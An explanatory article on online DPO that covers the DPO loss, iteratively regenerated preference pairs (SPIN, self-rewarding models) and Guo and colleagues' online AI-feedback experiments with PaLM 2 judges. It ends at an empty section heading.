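# Online DPO: training a language model on judged pairs of its own fresh responses

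## From fixed preference pairs to pairs regenerated in rounds, 2023 to January 2024

Online DPO trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses. At every training step the model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and an update makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The update rule is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for a dataset of comparisons fixed before training starts. That original form is now called offline DPO. From September 2023 to January 2024, several groups began to replace the fixed dataset with text from the model being trained, at first only once and then in a few long rounds.

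### Log-probabilities, preference pairs and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary; sampling one, appending it and repeating produces a response. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way,

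$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}),$$

with $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Such products get very small very quickly, so in practice everyone uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Working out that number does not require the model to write anything: one feeds in a finished text, from whatever source, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Offline DPO depends on this, and so does its main weakness. The literature borrows the word *policy* from reinforcement learning for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

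The raw material of the method is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a verdict on which is better. The better one is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. To turn verdicts into a training signal, most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

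$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Giving each response a single number is a strong assumption, because it rules out people preferring, on balance, A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO makes use of this freedom.

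A reward model estimates the hidden rewards, which nobody observes. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training on preference pairs minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the rejected one scores higher.

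With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to push the policy towards responses with high scores. Left to itself this goes badly, since a reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it trained on, and a policy under pressure to raise the score will leave that region. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which it learned to imitate example responses:

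$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

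Before DPO, the standard way to pursue this objective was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Writing text means picking discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate through a pick, so PPO learns by trial and error. The policy writes a batch of responses, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from each score, and a value model estimates what score to expect. The trainer then makes the responses that beat the estimate more likely, with a limit on how far one batch can move the policy, and the policy writes a new batch. Rafailov and colleagues objected that this procedure was unstable and that training several models with sampling inside the loop took too much computation. However, PPO's reward model always scored text that the current policy had just written, a property that offline DPO gave up.

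### The DPO loss, step by step

DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model and without rollouts. The derivation starts by solving the objective on paper for an arbitrary reward function $r$. For one prompt, the policy should maximize the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimizing the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution,

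$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi_r$ the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)-\log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself. It is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted: a response whose reward is higher by $\beta$ gains a factor of $e$, about 2.7, over its rival.

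As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is thus $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so the incomputable term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a prediction about preferences written entirely in terms of policies. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimal one and asking for the parameters that make the observed verdicts most likely yields the DPO loss. With the shorthand $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid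 x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with $\hat r_\theta$ as an implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Evaluating the loss on a pair takes four log-probabilities, for the chosen and the rejected response under the policy and under the reference policy. The implicit reward is also fully general in theory, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy can represent any reward function up to a prompt-dependent constant, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability.

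The gradient shows what a single update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward orders it. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a pair whose chosen response has gained 20 units of log-probability over the rejected one has weight 0.12, while a pair that has moved 20 units the wrong way has weight 0.88. In the original experiments, training without this weighting could make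 the model degenerate.

DPO's early results were good. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as evaluator, DPO beat the human-written reference summary about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both with deterministic decoding. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

### When the pairs come from another model

The derivation doesn't specify where the two responses should come from. Bradley–Terry applies, if it applies at all, to any two texts. The source of the responses wouldn't matter if there were unlimited pairs covering every possible response, but it matters a good deal in real datasets, which are finite.

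In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference policy generates both responses and people label them. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets, and their own experiments range between the two. For a task on positive film reviews, the SFT model generated four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and a sentiment classifier ranked them. The summarization pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training. The dialogue pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, with responses generated by an unidentified large language model. For dialogue, the group first fine-tuned its own model on the chosen responses so that the reference policy would give them a reasonable probability, though this did not directly raise the probability of the rejected ones. Only then did it run DPO.

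The policy is therefore trained to rank texts it may never write. If the other model often rambled and the policy does not, many pairs will teach the policy to avoid rambling, while the mistakes it does make appear in no pair. The KL penalty also offers less protection here than under PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering DPO implicitly, through the reference policy. PPO measures drift on the policy's own rollouts, whereas the DPO loss contains log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset.

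The other consequence follows from the loss, which depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training raises the chosen response by 10 units of log-probability and lowers the rejected one by 10, the loss on that pair is 0.13 with $\beta=0.1$. The loss is also 0.13 if the chosen response *falls* by 5 and the rejected one by 25. In that case both responses have become less likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability has gone to some third response that nobody has compared with anything. Training on a fixed dataset can't detect this. If the policy wrote new responses and a judge ranked them, the third response would eventually be sampled and judged.

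### The first regenerated pairs

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, were early to treat the source of the pairs as a problem. They describe DPO as an attempt to estimate the optimal policy from data, ideally from pairs sampled from that policy. Such pairs aren't available before training, because the optimal policy is what training is supposed to produce. But given a reward function, the closed-form solution above defines that policy, so one can approximate samples from it.

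Their method still needs a reward model, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preference pairs to predict which of two responses is better. The SFT policy, with 770 million parameters, writes 64 candidate responses per prompt. A filter then accepts candidates at random, each with probability $\exp\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among those not yet accepted, until it has eight. At their setting of $\beta=0.5$, a candidate one point below the best remaining one is accepted about 14% of the time. The same reward model then labels pairs among the eight, and DPO-style training follows. All this happens once, and the group calls the method offline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a looser and more common use of the term "rejection sampling", in which one generates candidates, keeps those a reward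 model scores highest, and fine-tunes on those alone. Liu and colleagues show that their own filter becomes this keep-the-best filter as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, which amounts to trusting the reward model completely.

Their comparison holds DPO's logistic loss fixed and varies the pairs. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, a PaLM 2 evaluator preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's target response 24.0% of the time with the original human-labelled pairs, 39.6% with pairs from the SFT policy, and 41.0% with the filtered pairs. On Reddit summaries the figures were 67.7%, 69.0% and 71.9%. In dialogue, nearly all the gain came from having the SFT policy, the starting point for training, write the responses, and filtering added little. Human raters ranked the systems differently. When they saw the three systems' summaries side by side, they chose the filtered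 version 48% of the time, the one from the original pairs 21%, and the one from unfiltered SFT pairs only 10%. The comparison also changes more than the source of the responses. The original pairs were judged by humans, while the regenerated pairs use other prompts and were judged by a ranking model that agrees with humans on 70 to 73% of held-out comparisons.

In December 2023, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turned the regeneration into a loop. Its main proposal was a new loss, the pairwise cringe loss. This loss raises the probability of the chosen response, as ordinary fine-tuning would, and lowers the probability of each token in the rejected response relative to a likely alternative from the model's own predictions. The update fades out smoothly once the chosen response is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. The team trained with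 this loss in two rounds, did the same with DPO, and called the DPO version iterative DPO, which became the usual name.

Round one was offline DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training methods of this kind, starting from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. For round two, the resulting policy wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions. AlpacaFarm's reward model, which stayed fixed, scored them, and the best and worst of the four became a pair. The group then trained again from the SFT model on the old and new pairs together. The second round raised DPO's win rate against an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs, and that of the cringe loss from 52.0% to 54.7%. PPO's win rate was 48.5%. The gain is hard to attribute because round two added fresh responses, 20,000 more prompts, and scores from a reward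 model that round one had not used. A run with the same prompts and reward model, but responses from some other model, would have isolated the effect of the fresh responses.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Xiong and colleagues, came out in the same month and studies the loop theoretically. It treats training on preferences as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and gets feedback on that action only, with the KL penalty as part of the objective. The paper gives algorithms for an offline setting with fixed comparisons, an online setting in which the learner gathers comparisons as it goes, and a hybrid of the two. The algorithms are guided by pessimism and optimism, both standard ideas in bandit theory. Under pessimism, a learner limited to old data should discount responses it has little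 evidence about, while under optimism, a learner that can request new verdicts should seek those responses out because they might turn out well. The paper reports that practical versions of the algorithms perform better than both DPO and the rejection-sampling method from September.

### Rounds without an outside judge

All of these loops needed a person or an automated judge to rank the new responses. Two methods published in January 2024 avoided the need for an external judge in very different ways.

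*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) removed judging altogether. Its method, SPIN, starts with an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of prompts and good answers. In each round, the current policy answers every prompt. The dataset's answer is always the chosen response and the policy's is always the rejected one. The loss is the DPO loss, except that the reference policy is the previous round's policy instead of the original SFT model, a change that later work would take up repeatedly. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which a new model learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from its predecessor's, and then replaces the predecessor.

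A pair from the paper shows what the policy picks up from such training. The question is how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and lists buses as historically the most popular choice. The untrained policy's answer gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, probably made up. After one round, the policy opens with a disclaimer like the dataset's and gives no figures. This change may be superficial, though. In another sample, the policy from a later round answers a question about Horsham's economy with the same kind of disclaimer, then gives growth forecasts to a decimal place.

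Training stops changing the policy once its answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. Every pair is then as likely to occur with chosen and rejected swapped as in its original order. Because the loss is convex, any change that improves the loss on a pair in one order worsens it at least as much in the reverse order. Chen and colleagues prove this and a partial converse, that a policy which does not match the data can still improve for a suitable choice of the coefficient that corresponds to $\beta$.

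The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from that set. The first round used 50,000 pairs, and each later round used 100,000, half of them from the previous round. The average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after the next three. Most of the rise came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems (26.76 to 38.97), and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (43.73 to 54.90). The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about a point.

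In one control, another pass of plain fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23, so imitation alone could gain little more from that data. In another, training longer on the first round's pairs levelled off below the second round's score, which suggests that the fresh rejected responses produced the further gain. For comparison, offline DPO from the same starting model, on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, scored 61.31, a little above SPIN's first round and below its second.

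Chen and colleagues refer throughout to human-annotated data and human responses, but by their own description UltraChat consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs, so the policy was learning to resemble a stronger model. Wherever the text comes from, the method cannot take the policy past the dataset, because training settles once the policy's responses match those in the dataset. The gains shrank to 0.19 points in the last round, which looks like an approach to that limit.

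Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to get past that ceiling. They argued that any reward model trained on human preferences and then frozen cannot improve while the policy trains. They had the policy judge its own responses, hoping it would get better at both responding and judging.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" starts with Llama 2 70B and fine-tunes it on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The resulting model, M1, has had no preference training. In each round that follows, a separate, fixed model generates new prompts, and the current policy writes four responses to each. The policy then grades each response out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and the grades are averaged, because they vary between attempts. The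 highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a pair, ties are discarded, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model. Two rounds produced M2 and M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled pairs used in the round | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
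| Agreement with human verdicts on held-out pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval prompts | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The model also became better at judging, but most of that improvement came before any self-rewarding took place. Training on 1,630 grading examples raised its agreement with humans from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds together added three points. The wording of the grading prompt had a larger effect than either kind of training. Before training on the grading examples, the model agreed with humans 65.1% of the time under the additive prompt and 26.6% under an earlier multiple-choice version.

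The last row of the table shows that responses more than doubled in length over two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. Some of the rise in win rate may therefore reflect a preference for long answers that the policy, as judge, shares with GPT-4. The group's own blind ratings of 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4 about the direction of progress, but people can prefer longer answers too. Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers did not improve between M1 and M3, and on MT-Bench the gains in maths, code and reasoning were smaller than in writing and the humanities. The group thinks the method mainly helps the model make better use of its existing knowledge. In an ablation, adding only the best self-graded responses as further fine-tuning examples did not help, whereas training on pairs did.

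*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified form of this loop, in which the policy's own log-probability replaces the written grade. The reward for a response in round $t$ is $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. No outside information enters the loop, and each round reinforces responses to which the model already assigns high probability. This is consistent with the table, where the evaluator increasingly favored the answers but they were not correct more often. The question remains open, however, because the paper also cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that raw log-probabilities did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

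The rounds in both January papers were long. One pass over the 6,942 pairs used to train M3, at 16 pairs per update, takes about 430 updates. A later SPIN round, with two passes over 100,000 pairs at 64 per update, takes about 3,100. By the end of a round, the policy was training on responses from a version of itself hundreds or thousands of updates old, so the mismatch that regeneration had removed at the start had partly returned. This continued until February 2024, when groups began drawing and judging new responses at every step.

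## Judging two fresh responses at every training step, February 2024

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, shortened the interval between generating responses and training on them to a single update. They used another language model to judge the responses. They called the method online AI feedback and its combination with the DPO loss "online DPO".

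The group argues that with a fixed dataset, the policy starts out different from the model that wrote the responses and drifts further from it during training. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, narrows only the initial gap. To show that this initial gap exists, the group measured log-probabilities under GPT-2 Large, an older open model. They were clearly lower for text by Google's PaLM 2-S than for GPT-2 Large's own text, including its responses that people had ranked lower.

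### The loop

Training needs a set of prompts, an SFT model, a judge and a loss. The SFT model is the starting policy, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy.

1. Draw a batch of prompts. The prompt set contains no responses and no labels.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy, with enough randomness that the two usually differ.
3. Show the judge the prompt and both responses.
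4. Label the response that the judge prefers as chosen and the other as rejected.
5. Compute the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy.
6. Compute the DPO loss, average it over the batch and update the policy.
7. Discard the pairs and start again with the updated policy.

Steps 5 and 6 are the same as in offline DPO. The extra work is in writing and judging the responses. Guo and colleagues used 128 prompts per batch, so each update required 256 new responses. They saw the policy's behavior change after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 judged pairs. Paying people to judge that many would have cost far too much, so they used a language model instead.

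Researchers call such data on-policy, meaning it comes from the policy being updated. Text from any other model, or from an older version of the same policy, is off-policy.

The policy's parameters affect the loss in two places. They determine the log-probabilities in step 5, and they also determined what the policy wrote in step 2. In offline DPO the parameters enter only through the loss, and in reinforcement learning only through the sampling. Differentiating the expected loss in full would therefore give two terms. With $\ell$ for the loss on one pair,

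$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues keep $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell]$ and drop the rest of the gradient. In code this takes a stop-gradient, which treats the sampled text and the verdict as fixed data. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) shows this by giving the parameters that produced the samples a separate symbol, $\theta_-$. Guo and colleagues present the shortcut as a practical choice and don't derive it. The dropped term would be of doubtful use anyway, because it lowers the loss by making low-loss pairs more common. The policy already ranks those pairs correctly by a wide margin, and it could write more of them without its responses getting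 any better.

Because no gradient passes through the judge, the judge can be anything that returns a verdict, such as a model behind a commercial API, a short program or a person.

The loop isn't tied to the DPO loss either. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response, policy to reference, minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Guo and colleagues tried three losses, each a function of this one number:

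$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad \ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{SLiC}}=\max(0,\,1-\beta h).$$

DPO always pushes $h$ upwards, with less force as $h$ grows. IPO (identity policy optimization) moves $h$ toward a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and pulls back any pair that has overshot it. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) pushes with constant force until $h$ reaches $1/\beta$ and then stops. $\beta$ has a different scale in each method. At the group's settings, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC, IPO's target gap is 0.5, whereas SLiC keeps pushing until the gap reaches 500, so it is almost always pushing on short responses. IPO also has a theoretical link to training on fresh samples, because *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that it is equivalent to Nash mirror descent, a method designed for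 online use.

The name "online DPO" also refers to an unrelated method. In *Online DPO*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2024) attach two small trainable modules to one model and train them at different speeds, with an extra loss term that depends on the gap between their preferences. At intervals, the modules swap roles if the slow one has the lower loss. The method trains on existing preference pairs that arrive in sequence, and aims to adapt quickly without forgetting earlier kinds of task. "Online" here refers to the stream of data, and the policy does not generate new responses for judging.

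### One step in numbers

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post and the judge is a reward model. All the numbers are invented. The policy writes summaries A and B and assigns them log-probabilities of −52 and −61. The reference policy assigns them −53 and −60, so the log-ratios are +1 for A and −1 for B.

The reward model scores A at 7.1 and B at 6.4, so A is the chosen response. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are +0.1 and −0.1, a margin of 0.2. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2)=0.598$, below the 0.693 it would be if the policy still matched the reference. The gradient weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-0.2)=0.1\times0.450=0.045$. The update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, each with this weight.

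The reward model's scores only determine which response is preferred. If A had scored 9 and B had scored 1, the update would have been the same.

Now suppose that A was too long. Trainers cap the length of responses during training, and the cap cut A off before the model produced the special end token that marks a finished response. The trainer subtracts a penalty of 1.0 from the score of any response without this token, so A drops to 6.1. B stays at 6.4 and becomes the chosen response. The texts and their log-probabilities have not changed, but the margin is now −0.2, the loss is 0.798 and the weight is 0.055.

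Reversing the label also reverses the update's direction and makes it about a fifth stronger, because the policy had been leaning toward the response now marked as worse. This is desirable for a length penalty but less so when the judge has made a mistake, because a wrong label on a pair that the policy ranks correctly gets more weight than the right label would have.

The penalty has an effect only when it changes which summary scores higher. If both summaries hit the cap, both lose 1.0 and their order stays the same. If A had led by 1.5 points, it would still have been chosen despite the penalty. A sensible penalty therefore depends on how far apart the reward model's scores usually are.

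### What can serve as the judge

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the judge is a prompted language model. It is given a description of what makes a response good, then the prompt and the two responses, with an instruction to answer 1 or 2. The trainer uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" rather than a generated answer. It rescales them to add up to one, repeats this with the responses in the opposite order, and averages the two results for each response.

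The averaging is there because the order of the responses affects such judges' verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is close enough to an even split that the difference could be chance. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at pairs of summaries where swapping the order changed the verdict. GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in 83% of its 329 such cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87% of its 908. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases. The same judge can evidently favor the first response in one setting and the second in another, so a fixed correction for favoring the first would be risky.

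Online DPO is more exposed to order effects than most uses of a judge, because its two responses come from the same policy and are often close in quality. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order effects are largest when the responses are close in quality.

Suppose response A gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so A becomes the chosen response and is treated the same as one that got 0.99 both times. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a stricter rule, under which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. This pair would then be a tie, and the trainer would have to skip it, which wastes two responses but keeps a nearly random label out of the training data.

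Reading token probabilities always gives the trainer a verdict. Some judges write out their reasoning first, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends as a remedy for order effects, and some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. The trainer then has to find the verdict in the judge's written response, which sometimes doesn't contain one. The safe options are to drop the pair or ask again, because a default label would train the policy on a preference that no judge expressed.

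Language models' preference for longer answers may be fading. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared fifteen judges and found this preference strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. But a judge that reads hundreds of thousands of pairs will often be a cheap model.

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to pairwise verdicts because they don't show how much better one response is than the other. They instead have the language model give each response a reward, then fine-tune the policy on its own responses, weighted according to those rewards. They report that these rewards agree with people more often than pairwise verdicts do, and that their method outperforms that of Guo and colleagues. The agreement result counts against pairwise judging, but the comparison of methods is harder to interpret because the loss changes along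 with the feedback. Online DPO could use the rewards too, but only to rank the responses.

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect the result, and two different texts rarely get exactly the same score. It also usually takes little compute, because it needs only one pass over each response and generates no text. Its weakness is that its scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data. Guo and colleagues regard this as offline DPO's mismatch problem moved from the policy to the judge. An early version of Hugging Face's documentation for online DPO also warns that the scores will be wrong unless the policy and the reward model use the same chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking.

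A rule-based check is a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Its result doesn't depend on a response's length or position and is the same every time, but it only works where a program can verify that an answer is correct. It also produces many ties. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of two independent attempts is right is $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for a problem it solves half the time and 18% for one it solves nine times in ten. The remaining pairs are ties and give no information about which response is better, which is one reason later work samples more than two responses per prompt.

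### The experiments with PaLM 2

In most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of their three model sizes, as the policy and PaLM 2-L, the largest, as the judge. They took prompts from existing preference datasets for Reddit summarization and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data. For DPO they set $\beta$ to 0.1. Offline DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs in those datasets.

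On summaries, both versions improved quickly over the SFT model. Offline DPO then began to overfit, and its win rate dropped sharply at around 3,500 updates. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 updates. Gemini Pro evaluated the policies for these curves, while PaLM 2-L was the judge during training. Using a different model for evaluation lowers the risk of crediting a policy for fitting PaLM 2-L's biases. Both models agreed with human verdicts about 70% of the time.

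For the main comparison, the group picked the best version of each policy, so offline DPO's late collapse did not lower its results. Three human raters then scored responses from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
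| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The paper doesn't give the number of examples behind these figures, and it may be small. The DPO percentages for summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91, and the IPO percentages fit 54 examples. Even with only 91 examples, 58 wins to 7 losses would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

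The group also compared online DPO with two reinforcement-learning baselines that train the policy against a reward model. The reward model learns from human verdicts in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and from PaLM 2-L's verdicts in RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). When raters saw summaries from all four systems together, they preferred online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The rest were ties.

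Online DPO and RLAIF both get their feedback from PaLM 2-L, but RLAIF gets it through a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. The paper's conclusion attributes the gap between 58% and 3% to the training procedures, but this difference in feedback could also contribute. A further run by Guo and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge. This version beat RLAIF, which suggests that the DPO update contributed something, but it won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging directly. Much of the advantage therefore came from having PaLM 2-L judge every pair. They attribute this to the reward model going out of date as the policy changes, though a reward model that was less accurate from the start would produce the same result.

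Length is a possible confounder here too, since online DPO's responses were much longer than those of the other systems. The researchers sorted the summaries into six groups by length, and online DPO's scored higher than the others at the same length. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The control is imperfect, because summaries of equal length from two systems may be of different posts.

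A more serious difficulty is that online DPO differs from offline DPO in two ways. It uses fresh responses, and its verdicts come from a large language model instead of humans. The test of judge size shows how much the second difference matters. The group repeated the online run on summaries with smaller judges, and Gemini Pro compared the results with the same baselines.

| Judge for online DPO | Win rate against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
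|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With either of the smaller judges, whose labels were mediocre, online DPO did worse than offline DPO, which used older pairs labelled by humans. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy trained with the smallest judge 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. The large margins in the main results depended on a judge much bigger than the policy. The paper doesn't report an offline run on pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L, which would have shown how much using fresh responses helped by itself.

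The result with small judges is not universal. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy won 59.4% of comparisons against offline DPO when the weaker PaLM 2-XS was its judge, and 89.3% when PaLM 2-L was. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can help a stronger policy because picking the better of two responses is easier than writing one. They also caution that their evaluation prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, that they trained few policies larger than PaLM 2-XS, and that a judge may struggle more as responses improve and become harder to tell apart.

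### Rewording the judge's prompt

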